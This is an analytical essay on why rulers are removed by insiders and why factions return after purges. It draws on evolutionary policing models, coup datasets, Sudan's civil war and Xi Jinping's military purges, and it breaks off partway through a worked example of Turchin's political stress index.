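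Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for the predicted patterns in Switzerland, whose 26 cantons have separate police forces under one criminal code. He could not measure relatedness, so he used an index of similarity that falls as a canton's population and its proportion of foreigners rise. Less similar cantons had more crime, controlling for police spending, and spent more on police per head. His figures imply that Geneva had about 141 recorded crimes per 1,000 inhabitants in 2009 and spent about 790 francs per head on police in 2008, while Appenzell Innerrhoden had 27 crimes per 1,000 and spent about 240 francs per head.

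Cantons with more policing had more crime in any given year, probably because crime leads governments to spend on police. Between 2005 and 2007, however, crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that increased spending and rose in the 6 that reduced it. All of this fits the theory, but differences between urban and rural cantons could also explain it, and much more simply. Geneva, for example, is a city on an international border, while Appenzell Innerrhoden is a rural canton of 16,000 people. The similarity index cannot separate the effect of relatedness from the effect of living in a city.

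### Why the strongest members take over policing

Policing has its own free-rider problem, because a member who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others still benefits from the order. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2010) compares punishment by individual members with "pool-punishment", in which members commit resources to a common fund for sanctions. Taxes that fund a police force work in much the same way.

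Without such a fund, the job tends to fall to whoever can do it most cheaply. In his 1996 paper, Frank let members differ in strength by replacing the 1 in the vigour term with k, a member's own resources, which average 1. Provided the differences are not too large, each member then invests

a* + (k − 1)/c

in policing, where a* is the investment of an average member. Suppose half the members have 7.5 per cent more than the average and half have 7.5 per cent less, and policing costs 0.1 per unit. The difference in resources is then worth 0.075/0.1 = 0.75 units of policing. In Frank's example the average investment is about 0.75 too, so the strong do twice the average amount and the weak do none.

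All members still compete equally hard, and the strong put their whole surplus into policing. Because the formula divides by c, a small difference in strength matters more when policing takes few resources. Frank also gives reasons outside the equation for the strong to police. They can control weak members more easily, and they have more to protect if they already do most of the group's breeding. Ågren and colleagues report an example from superb fairy-wrens, Australian birds whose helpers share in feeding the young. When experimenters prevented helpers from helping, the breeding males punished the helpers.

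The model therefore predicts a separate class of enforcers even in a group whose members start out almost equal. Oddly, it also predicts that these enforcers do all the policing but end up no better off than anyone else.

### Did policing create larger individuals, or only preserve them?

The biologist Koos Boomsma argued in a 2022 book that conflict resolution mattered little when the major transitions began. Bourke (2023) summarises this argument and disputes part of it in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*.

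Boomsma starts from groups that a single pair founds for life and that no outsider joins. Cells descended from one fertilised egg have a relatedness of 1 to each other. In an insect family with one mother and one father, a daughter has an average relatedness of 0.5 both to her siblings and to any offspring of her own, so her genes spread equally well whichever she raises. If helping her mother is even slightly more efficient than breeding alone, and remains so for many generations, selection favours helping. Entire generations of daughters then become permanent workers, with no conflict to suppress. In this account, worker policing only refined a transition that had already happened.

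Bourke agrees about cells, though he adds that their peaceful start depended on earlier suppression of conflicts among genes. He disagrees about insects, because a daughter faces another choice besides whether to stay and help. As a larva, she may develop into a worker or a new queen. If she lets a sister become queen instead, she exchanges offspring, with a relatedness of 0.5, for nieces and nephews, with a relatedness of 0.25 (0.375 in ants, bees and wasps). The adults in the colony have no such stake in which larva becomes queen.

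Later she may be able to replace her mother and raise offspring instead of siblings. By this measure, the change makes no difference to her, but it makes a large difference to the old queen, who would get grandchildren instead of offspring, and to the other workers, who would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. The colony therefore has a succession conflict even though all its members are close relatives.

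A worker can replace the queen only if she has mated with an outsider, which Boomsma's closed groups would not allow. Bourke replies that biologists have not established that colonies with permanent workers descended only from closed groups. Workers in many simpler colonies mate with outsiders and take over. He also notes that bumblebee workers, though a permanent caste, still have the organ for storing sperm, which suggests that workers' ability to breed disappeared in stages. These points make Bourke's view plausible, but they do not show what happened in the earliest colonies.

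Both biologists attribute the most complete union, that of cells in a body, to the cells' having shared interests from the beginning. Policing became important as bodies grew and mutations made their cells less alike. Copies of a single AI might start with similarly high relatedness, but states have always had to govern people whose interests already differed.

### What states have that the model lacks

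The biologist Richard Alexander extended the idea of fair meiosis to human law. Frank quotes him as writing that laws regulate people's "reproductive strivings" to preserve unity in the larger group. Enforced monogamy was one of his examples. If powerful men may not take many wives, the young men the group needs as soldiers have less to fight about within the group. Alexander thought such levelling laws spread because they made groups more successful against other groups.

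Frank's equation also assumes many groups. If one group contained everybody, its success would benefit all members equally, giving none an advantage over the rest, so natural selection would not favour members who used their own resources for policing. A ruler without foreign rivals would likewise have less reason to make his own society more equal.

In Frank's model, members cannot choose to leave their group. In a separate model of ostracism, cooperators can expel selfish members, who then receive nothing further. When a province leaves a state, however, it takes its land and taxpayers with it, so the state loses too.

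In the equation, the herders also compete individually, each against the group average. Sixty of them might instead agree to police only the other forty, then split into new alliances once the forty had nothing left to take. The equation cannot describe this because it applies the same level of policing, ā, to everyone.

Most importantly, the model assumes that police gain nothing from their role. They block a fixed fraction of all competition without having to identify the competitors, never take bribes, and cannot use their position to enlarge their own share. Alexander was more realistic in presuming that unity benefits the people who make and enforce the laws. Honeybee workers police each other by eating each other's eggs, but some also lay their own. Bourke notes that in some insect colonies, the conflict over who produces the males ends with the workers killing the queen.

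## Why are rulers removed by their own insiders?

Relatives and ministers killed many of the kings of Europe and China, and modern dictators also have most to fear from the people around them. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), examined authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish how 303 of them fell:

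| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The table leaves out rulers who died naturally in office and those who left by an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. It also omits interim leaders and 13 others whose exit was unclear. The 68 per cent therefore covers only rulers who were removed against the rules, and is not a dictator's overall chance of being removed by insiders. Still, Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

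Svolik defines an insider as anyone from the ruler's inner circle, the government or the security forces, and he calls every removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldier took part. One of his examples is Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues in the Soviet leadership forced him out in 1964 and announced that he had retired. The Soviet regime survived his removal. Coups account for a smaller share of regime collapses than of leaders' removals, but they are still the most common cause. *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019), a draft by the political scientist Jack Paine, cites a figure of 35 per cent for the share of authoritarian collapses since 1945 that were caused by coups.

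The count is also more reliable about who finally removed a ruler than about who caused the removal, because the roles of crowds and insiders are hard to separate. Svolik describes how a rally of about 100,000 people in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989. Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse the crowd, but as protests spread across the country the army stopped using force, and within three days he was under arrest. This was a popular uprising, but it succeeded because soldiers allowed it to. In other countries, officers have removed a ruler because protests had made him a liability.

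### Coups since 1945

Most researchers define a coup more narrowly than Svolik does. Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* defines it as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. A coup counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in August 1991 failed by that standard.

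Even with a clear definition, coups are hard to count. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 possible events and rejected about 800 of them, including 171 for which they could find no evidence that anything had happened. They also excluded plots and rumours, because governments often invent plots to justify arresting their opponents. Their final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded.

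The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026, for a total of 1,161 events. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54 per cent succeeded. That rate is high for something so dangerous, but plotters presumably act only when they think they are likely to succeed, and those who back out leave little trace.

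Coups were most frequent in the mid-1960s. Powell and Thyne recorded twelve successful ones in 1963 and twelve in 1966. The number then fell unevenly, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. But soldiers seized power in several African countries from Mali in 2020 to Niger and Gabon in 2023, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added another attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

Rich democracies have had almost no coups. Europe accounts for 12 of the 457 attempts up to 2010, even though it contained several dictatorships for much of that time. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* attributes most of the recent coups to a belt of very poor countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Thailand is the main exception, with around twenty coups since 1932 despite decades of rapid growth. Wealth and democracy usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which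 protects a government, though Thailand suggests that growth alone is not enough. Unlike dictatorships, democracies also give ambitious insiders a way to replace the leader without risking their lives.

### Why a ruler and his allies cannot make a binding deal

Few dictators control enough resources to rule alone. They depend on generals, party bosses or rich families, whom Svolik calls the ruling coalition, and promise them a share of power and income. If a dictator breaks that promise, his allies have no independent authority to appeal to, whereas a minister or party cheated by a democratic leader can go to court or wait for the next election. The allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him, and he knows that carrying it out is dangerous for them.

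A simplified example shows how uncertainty about whether a revolt would succeed weakens a ruler's insiders. Suppose a ruler and his generals agree to split a yearly revenue of 100 evenly. A successful revolt would leave the generals with 80, because the fighting destroys the rest, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. If success were certain, the ruler would not dare to cut their 50. If the chance of success is one half, a revolt is worth only 40 to them on average, so he can cut their share to 41 and they still do better by accepting the cut. With less money, they can pay fewer soldiers. If this lowers their chance of success to 40 per cent, a revolt is worth 32, and he can cut their share again, to 33.

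Generals who see where this is leading have good reason to revolt at the first cut, while they are still strong, so the ruler has good reason to hide it from them. An earlier model, in Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), treated this as the basic conflict inside a dictatorship. The ruler is tempted to use his position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup.

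Secrecy also produces false alarms. A minister's dismissal may be routine, or it may be the start of an attack on all his friends, and the friends have to guess which. Svolik thinks this is why many dictatorships have politburos, juntas and councils that meet regularly under fixed rules. These bodies let the ruler's allies check whether he is keeping his word, even though they cannot force him to keep it. This makes the allies less likely to launch a coup over a misunderstanding. Svolik's main example is China, where the leading party and government bodies began meeting regularly after Deng Xiaoping's reforms in the 1980s.

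But such rules last only while somebody is strong enough to defend them. In 2018, China abolished the two-term limit that would have required Xi Jinping to give up the presidency.

### Rulers who escape their allies

Some dictators free themselves from the threat of a coup. Svolik distinguishes *contested autocrats*, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, from *established autocrats*, whose allies no longer can. Joseph Stalin began as first among equals in the Soviet leadership. By the end of the 1930s, he had killed or imprisoned so many of its members that no official could feel safe from him.

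Established autocrats tend to rule for a long time, and when they lose power, it is usually for reasons unrelated to their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. Svolik therefore argues that not every dictator lives in permanent fear of his inner circle. Most of the 205 removals by insiders that he counted were of rulers who had not yet become established.

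He also expects few rulers to win it, because a ruler has to get away with several seizures of power in a row. If each of five seizures has a 70 per cent chance of passing without a successful revolt, the chance of surviving all five is only about 17 per cent. Those who survive can look invincible afterwards, although many may just have been lucky.

Established autocracy is the strongest evidence that a single ruler can suppress elite defection. But he does it by destroying anyone who could check him, and he cannot easily pass his control on to a successor. Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed Stalin, but his colleagues removed him eleven years after Stalin's death. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad spent his last years eliminating potential rivals to his son Bashar, who had trained as an eye doctor, and assembling a coalition of old comrades, businessmen and party officials to support him. Bashar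 took over in 2000, and no insider overthrew him, but he fled in December 2024 as rebels entered Damascus. They had begun their offensive less than two weeks earlier, and much of his army had given up without a fight.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. It suggests that a ruler with no serious enemies should keep his army weak, and that one who faces a rebellion has to strengthen his army and accept a higher risk of a coup.

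McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that this reasoning overlooks what happens after the coup. A general who seizes the palace as a rebel army approaches the capital will have to fight the rebels himself. The stronger they are, the less his new position is worth, so a severe threat should make him more loyal. A ruler who knows how severe the threat is can then give the army enough resources to deal with it without tempting the army to turn on him.

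The dilemma returns when the generals know more about the enemy than the ruler does. They want money and freedom from interference, and they might lose both if they report honestly. The ruler knows this, so he may disbelieve them even when they are telling the truth. He can set up a second intelligence service to check on the first, but its agents will also know things he does not. This is the principal-agent problem again, and it would arise even if the generals did not especially want power.

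Loyalty that depends on a common enemy also disappears when the enemy does, so a ruler who relies on it may prefer an ongoing rivalry to complete victory.

The available evidence does not clearly support the idea that danger makes insiders loyal. Curtis Bell and Jun Koga Sudduth found in 2017 that coup attempts were about 82 per cent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. But that average combines weak and strong rebellions, and McMahon and Slantchev expect loyalty only when the rebellion is strong. Badly run states may also have more coups and more civil wars, which could explain some of the correlation.

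Soldiers can be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to defend the ruler against a rebellion or a crowd, as the Romanian army did. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies. A new government will need an army, and a competent one has a good chance of surviving the change intact, so its officers have little reason to die for the old ruler. In Egypt in 2011, the generals sided with the protesters against President Hosni Mubarak and then ran the country themselves.

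On this view, a ruler can depend on a competent army only against a movement that would destroy the officers too. In Malaysia from the 1940s to the 1970s, for instance, business elites had good reason to support the government because they expected to lose everything under communism.

Assad's fall in Syria fits only half of Paine's argument. His soldiers declined to defend him, but they were badly paid and exhausted rather than competent, and the new government dissolved their army. Soldiers sometimes stop fighting for a ruler because they expect to lose, regardless of what will happen to them afterwards.

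### Sharing power or shutting rivals out

A ruler can try to placate a dangerous rival with a place in the government. According to Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), the central idea in recent research on dictatorships is that rulers have to share power to keep the support of people outside their inner circle. But a post worth having may also give its holder the means to take over.

In Chad in 1979, a peace agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. The parties were also supposed to merge their armies, but before they did, the defence minister, Hissène Habré, turned his troops against the government and won in 1982.

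Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, uses this case to show that the ruler and the rival each have reason to distrust the other. Earlier theories focused on the ruler, who may promise a share of the revenue and later withdraw it. But the rival cannot credibly promise not to use his new strength either. If he could, both might prefer a deal to war. Since he cannot, the ruler may choose to fight while the rival is still weak. The rival's strength can also sometimes hold an agreement together, because the ruler is less able to cheat someone who can fight back.

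*The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* models this choice. Suppose a ruler and one rival divide a revenue of 100. A rival inside the government has a guaranteed income, say 40, and can attempt a coup. A rival outside has no guaranteed income and can only rebel, which is less likely to succeed than a coup. Either fight destroys a fifth of the revenue, and the loser gets nothing. To prevent a fight, the ruler can offer the rival something extra, up to a limit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60.

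Suppose a coup would succeed 60 per cent of the time and a rebellion 30 per cent. A coup is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to the included rival, who will stay peaceful if he gets 8 on top of his guaranteed 40. A rebellion is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 to the excluded rival, and the ruler has to offer him the full 24 to keep him peaceful. The table applies the model's equations to invented figures and leaves out the popular movement that Paine adds later.

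| | Rival shares power | Rival excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Income the rival needs to stay peaceful | 48 | 24 |
| Chance that the ruler cannot pay and they fight | 13% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival overthrows the ruler | 8% | 12% |
| Ruler's expected income | 49 | 68 |

Excluding a rival triples the risk of a fight and makes the ruler more likely to fall, but it still leaves him better off, because he would have to give an insider so much to keep the peace. In Paine's account, rulers want the benefits of office and may accept some risk of losing power to keep more of those benefits. Many political scientists instead assume that dictators put survival above everything else.

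The usual view is that a ruler will share power with a rival who is dangerous enough outside the government. In the example, if a rebellion's chance of success rises to 50 per cent, the ruler expects only 47 from exclusion, and sharing power becomes slightly better. Paine objects that whatever makes a rival dangerous as a rebel, such as a large following, also tends to make him more dangerous as a minister. If his chance of succeeding in a coup rises to 80 per cent at the same time, the ruler expects only 28 from sharing power and excludes him again.

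### Roessler's trade-off

Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, studied the same choice in sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers have often excluded whole ethnic groups from government. He combined existing data on which groups held power with his own records of the ethnicity of people who took part in coups and rebellions. He found that exclusion lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. Paine calculates from Roessler's later data that groups with posts in the central government were 2.2 times as likely to carry out a successful coup as groups without them.

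Rulers were especially likely to exclude the friends who had helped them take power. These people know how to seize a government and often command troops. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of Roessler's argument, members of a new ruling group build personal networks in the security forces because none of them can be sure that the others won't attempt a coup. Each member builds a network for protection, but the others see it as preparation for a coup.

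In the first three years after such a purge, the former allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times as likely to rebel as they had been while they held power at the top. Their earlier rate of rebellion was low, since people who run the government have little reason to rebel. Rulers may also purge the allies who were already closest to turning on them, in which case the purge did not cause all of the increase.

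Habré took power in Chad as a disloyal minister and later lost it to Idriss Déby, a former commander of his army. In 1989 Habré accused Déby of plotting against him. Déby escaped to Sudan, gathered a rebel force and took the Chadian capital in December 1990.

Excluding one group from power does not reliably prevent coups, because it makes the ruler more dependent on the people who remain. Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, a northerner, purged southern ministers and officers in 1966. Five years later, Idi Amin, a fellow northerner whom Obote had promoted to head of the army, overthrew him.

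The pattern also appears outside Africa. Paine reports that between 1945 and 2010, authoritarian regimes that excluded ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30 per cent of years, compared with 15 per cent for more inclusive regimes. The comparison does not prove that exclusion causes war, because a government already at odds with a large minority is likely both to exclude it and to fight it.

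### Armies built to fail at coups

Excluding rivals is one form of coup-proofing, which means making it harder for insiders to seize power. A ruler can also promote officers for loyalty instead of ability, move them around before they gain a following, or station the best units far from the capital. Many rulers create a separate armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militia, as a counterweight to the army. Plotters in the army must then expect to fight that force and must hide their plans from more people.

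These measures make the army less able to put down a rebellion, because its units distrust each other and its commanders were chosen for obedience. Jonathan Powell, who also compiled the coup data, found in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) that African states with more counterweights were significantly more likely to face civil conflict. He describes leaders who fear coups as substituting one risk for another. This can make sense for the ruler, even though it is terrible for his country, because a coup can remove him in a few hours, while rebels may spend years in a distant province without reaching the palace.

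Rebellions sometimes start within the army. Inkstick Media's *Civil workshopping* summarises Theodore McLauchlin's research on armies that broke apart, such as Lebanon's in 1976 and Libya's and Syria's in 2011. In dictatorships built around one man, officers who might lead a coup often serve far from the capital and cannot claim to speak for the whole military. A discontented officer in that position may find it easier to gather supporters gradually and start a civil war than to stage a coup. McLauchlin concludes that regimes with good protection against coups are "far from invulnerable to military disintegration".

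### Sudan's second army

Sudan has had nearly every kind of elite defection in a single generation. Omar al-Bashir, an army brigadier, took power in a coup in 1989 and had good reason to expect another. From 2003, his government armed militias known as the Janjaweed against rebels in the western region of Darfur. In 2013, it reorganised many of them into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) under Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, usually called Hemedti. The RSF gave Bashir a counterweight to the regular army. It also gained its own income by taking control of gold mines in Darfur.

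The counterweight failed the first time Bashir needed it. In April 2019, after months of mass protests, the army removed him, and Hemedti joined the generals instead of fighting them. A second force deters a coup only if its commander would lose by changing sides. Hemedti gained by it, becoming deputy to the army's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, in the council that replaced Bashir. The military then agreed to share power with civilians, but Burhan and Hemedti overthrew the civilians in October 2021.

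A later plan to restore civilian rule required the RSF to merge into the army. The army wanted this done in about two years, and Hemedti asked for ten. The problem Svolik describes lay behind this dispute. A merger would leave Hemedti with no troops to hold Burhan to any promise, but until it happened, Burhan would have to live with a rival who could attack him at any time. Foreign mediators could propose terms, but no one could enforce them on two men with armies. Fighting broke out in Khartoum, the capital, on 15 April 2023.

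The war has driven more than ten million people from their homes. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025. That July, the RSF and its allies named a rival government, and in October they took El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur, after a siege of about eighteen months. This left the RSF in control of most of the west, while the army held the capital, the north and the east.

On Rozov's reading of Weber, rulers must be able to take back the force they delegate. Sudan's rulers had lost that ability well before the shooting started. Saudi Arabia has also kept a counterweight to its army, a separate National Guard, for decades, but the two have never gone to war with each other. Princes have usually commanded the Saudi guard, and the state pays for it, whereas Hemedti had his own gold and his own recruits.

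## Why do factions return after purges and bans?

Unlike Hemedti, most officials depend on one organisation for income, rank and sometimes personal safety, so they compete by forming factions with colleagues. Ruling parties have banned factions and expelled, jailed or shot the people in them. New factions have usually formed afterwards, sometimes among officials who owed their jobs to the purge.

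### The Soviet ban of 1921

In March 1921, the Tenth Congress of the Russian Communist Party ordered every group with its own platform to dissolve. Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base were in revolt, and Lenin had lost patience with two organised groups of critics inside the party. A secret clause allowed the Central Committee, which ran the party between congresses, to expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Karl Radek, a committee member who died in a Soviet prison in 1939, voted for the rule even though he warned that somebody might one day use it against the people voting for it.

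The ban did not stop the party's leaders from forming alliances. By 1923, Joseph Stalin, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev were working together against Leon Trotsky. Zinoviev and Kamenev later broke with Stalin and joined Trotsky. Stalin defeated all three with the help of Nikolai Bukharin, then turned on Bukharin in 1928. Each time, the winners accused the losers of factionalism. An alliance that controlled the Central Committee could present its views as the party's own, so in practice the ban applied only to minorities and made it more dangerous to be in one. Stalin had an advantage because, as general secretary from 1922, he oversaw the appointment of local party secretaries, who influenced the choice of delegates to the congresses.

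In the 1930s, Stalin went from expelling his rivals to killing them. Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that the secret police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, or about 70 per cent. Stalin also had two successive heads of the secret police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot.

Terror suppressed organised opposition to Stalin himself, but it also opened thousands of posts. Leonid Brezhnev, an engineer in his early thirties, became a regional party secretary in Dnipropetrovsk in 1939. He later promoted many old associates from that region, and in 1964 he helped remove Khrushchev.

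Rivalry among Stalin's subordinates resumed while he was still alive. In 1950, after a long contest between the followers of Georgy Malenkov and those of the late Andrei Zhdanov, the regime executed several of Zhdanov's former associates from Leningrad. In 1957, Malenkov and most of the other top leaders tried to dismiss Khrushchev. He appealed to the Central Committee, where many members owed him their posts, and won. The official charge against the losers was once again factionalism, but this time they were not executed, and Malenkov went to manage a power station in Kazakhstan.

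### China's empty seats

The Chinese Communist Party also forbids factions, and its leader, Xi Jinping, has removed senior officials faster than any Chinese leader since Mao Zedong. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended the committee's meeting in October 2026. The party had elected 205 full members and 171 alternates four years earlier, so about a quarter of the seats were empty. The committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, compared with 14 a year before. HK01's *五中全會｜開除33名高層黨籍 含馬興瑞張又俠 改革開放後最多* reported that the 33 expulsions were the most at any such meeting since 1978.

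The army lost the most. Of the 44 uniformed officers who became full members in 2022, only two still have their seats, according to The Tribune's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026). The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. Xi has since removed five:

| Officer | Post | Party expelled him | Official grounds |
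|---|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | June 2024 | Corruption |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | October 2025 | Breaches of discipline, crimes involving very large sums |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | October 2025 | Breaches of discipline, crimes involving very large sums |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | September 2026 | Disloyalty, forming factions, corruption |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | September 2026 | Disloyalty, forming factions, corruption |

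Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the army's longtime head of discipline, remain. By February 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, had counted more than 100 senior officers below them who had been removed since 2022, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

The official charges are weak evidence that the accused led factions. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* quotes the official statement that Zhang and Liu "formed cliques and factions", but the statement names no other members and describes no plot. A ruler can bring that charge against almost anyone who has friends. The corruption charges may well be true. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, points out in Infobae's *Xi Jinping amplía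 la purga de generales de alto rango en China* (2026) that the commission handles vast military purchases, which create many chances for bribery. But if bribery is common, it does not explain why investigators pursue one general and not another.

### A sign of strength or weakness?

After the 2025 meeting, Neil Thomas, who studies Chinese politics at the Asia Society Policy Institute, argued that Xi was purging faster because he was "firmly in control", according to Lokmat Times' *Party leaders fall from grace at Fourth Plenum* (2025). The commentator Chen Pokong instead reads the vacancies as a sign of insecurity and unresolved power struggles. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* took his view from The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the party has banned and persecuted. The newspaper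 is hostile to the party, but Chen may still be right.

Chen's best evidence is that Xi has removed people from his own circle. Zhong Shaojun and Fang Yongxiang, successive heads of the military commission's general office, both lost their party membership in October. Thomas replies that Xi has been in charge for so long that nearly every senior official has been promoted under him. Any large purge would therefore hit people he promoted, whether or not he was losing control.

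No general is known to have used troops to resist dismissal, which supports Thomas's view. In Svolik's terms, Xi looks like an established autocrat, whose allies can no longer credibly threaten him. But he seems unable to tell in advance which officers will satisfy him. In 2023, for example, he replaced the commander of the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, with Wang Houbin from the navy, presumably because an outsider would have few ties to the old leadership. The party expelled Wang two years later. Singh reports in *How Xi Jinping’s sweeping military purge echoed* that no successor had appeared in public as of late October 2026.

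Fear makes this harder to fix. In the Indian Express article *In the name of discipline, Xi has centralised power further*, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that when all officials are trying to protect themselves, "errors rarely travel upward". An honest report of a failed missile test could end its author's career. Xi therefore learns less about his officers and has less information when he chooses their replacements.

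Xi has also left posts empty. The October meeting confirmed the expulsion of 24 full members but promoted only ten alternates, and it added nobody to the military commission. The Takshashila analyst thinks Xi prefers an understaffed system to a corrupt one. He may also be leaving posts empty because the party will choose a new leadership in the second half of 2027, and anyone appointed now would need vetting again within a year.

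### How a purge produces new factions

There are never enough high offices for everyone who wants one. China's ruling party has about 100 million members, but in 2022 it had 205 full seats on the Central Committee, 24 on the Politburo above it and seven on the Politburo's Standing Committee. A purge changes who holds these seats but doesn't make them less desirable.

Promotion depends partly on patrons. A leader choosing among hundreds of colonels cannot know them all, so he relies on generals who do. A colonel without a general to recommend him may never be promoted, and a general who recommends him gains a grateful subordinate. Neither needs to intend disloyalty. He Weidong and Miao Hua served in the same army group in Fujian province, where Xi spent seventeen years as an official, and both rose fast. According to Infobae's *Quiénes son los generales y funcionarios expulsados del Partido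 Comunista Chino* (2025), observers called them part of a "Fujian faction". Shared service is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but it is how officers get to know each other.

Factions can form around a post as much as around the person who holds it. Miao's department handled promotions, so ambitious officers had reason to cultivate whoever ran it. He was the third general in charge of the army's political and organisational work whom Xi had purged, according to ChinaFile's *Xi Jinping’s Purges Have Escalated. Here’s Why They Are Unlikely to Stop* (2025). The post itself probably attracts followers and bribes, which is a likelier explanation than bad luck for three corrupt or disloyal appointments in a row.

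When a patron falls, everyone he promoted becomes a suspect. Dennis Wilder, a former senior China analyst at the CIA, expects Xi to keep removing Zhang Youxia's subordinates until he thinks Zhang's influence is gone. Those subordinates need another protector, and may find one by informing on their colleagues. Other officers compete for the vacancies. Zhang Shengmin became vice-chairman of the military commission after He Weidong's expulsion, and joined the Politburo in October 2026. Any ambitious officer can see from his rise that being on the investigating side can help a career, though it does not show that he engineered anyone's fall.

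In Frank's model of policing, members are penalized in proportion to how hard they compete, and even a small penalty can sharply reduce competition. The threat of prison or death in a purge does not have this effect because a purge mostly punishes those who lose, including some who never competed, and often rewards the winners. An official who avoids all alliances is not safe, since nobody will defend him if a rival denounces him. A harsher penalty therefore gives him more reason to find allies, though he will hide them better.

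### Why the ruler's colleagues do not stop him

A ruler's senior colleagues could often protect themselves if they acted together. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), an article in *Rationality and Society*, examines why some coalitions resist only weakly when a dictator takes power at their expense, even though they are strong enough to push back. One plausible reason is the free-rider problem that also weakens policing, since each member would rather somebody else took the risk of objecting.

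The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple form of the problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a ruler wants to take control of all military promotions, which would cost each of his generals 100. Any one of them can stop him by objecting, but it will cost the objector 50. A single general would always object, because losing 50 is better than losing 100. With n generals who all reason alike, each stays silent with probability

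q = (50/100)^{1/(n − 1)}.

With two generals, each stays silent half the time, and the ruler succeeds when both do, which happens 25 per cent of the time. With ten, each stays silent about 93 per cent of the time, and the ruler succeeds about 46 per cent of the time. Adding generals who could stop him therefore makes him more likely to succeed. If the generals also divide a fixed sum among themselves, each has less to lose in a larger group, until no one has enough at stake to justify objecting.

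Stopping a real ruler usually takes several people acting together. If it takes five generals, each has to trust that the other four will act and that none will report him. Kaire (2022) argues in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* that elites without cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where he shares power widely.

A faction is one way to solve this problem. A few officers who have known each other for twenty years can share risks and punish a member who lets the others down. But a faction can look to the ruler like preparation for a coup, as did the protective networks that Roessler described. Breaking it up makes him safer temporarily but leaves each officer more exposed, and so more in need of allies.

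### Turchin's elite overproduction

How fiercely people compete also depends on how many of them want each post. Peter Turchin, a population ecologist who turned to history, calls a surplus of candidates for elite positions *elite overproduction*. In his account, frustrated candidates become a counter-elite, who look for supporters among discontented workers. In *Ages of Discord* (2016), he adapted an earlier index by the sociologist Jack Goldstone to measure this danger for a whole country. The political stress index is

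Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

The first factor, mass mobilisation potential, rises when wages fall behind the economy and when more people are young and live in cities:

MMP = (1/w) × (urban share) × (share aged 20–29),

where w is the typical wage divided by output per head. Elite mobilisation potential is

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN),

where ε is the average elite income divided by output per head, E is the number of people in the elite, including those seeking a place in it, N is the population and s is the number of government offices per inhabitant. E/(sN) is therefore the number of elite competitors per office. State fiscal distress, SFD, is public debt as a share of the economy multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

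Consider an invented country over thirty years:

| | Before | After | Effect on Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage, w | 1.0 | 0.8 | × 1.25 |
| Urban share | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| Share aged 20–29 | 0.15 | 0.15 | none |
| Relative elite income, ε | 5 | 5 | none |
| Competitors per office | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
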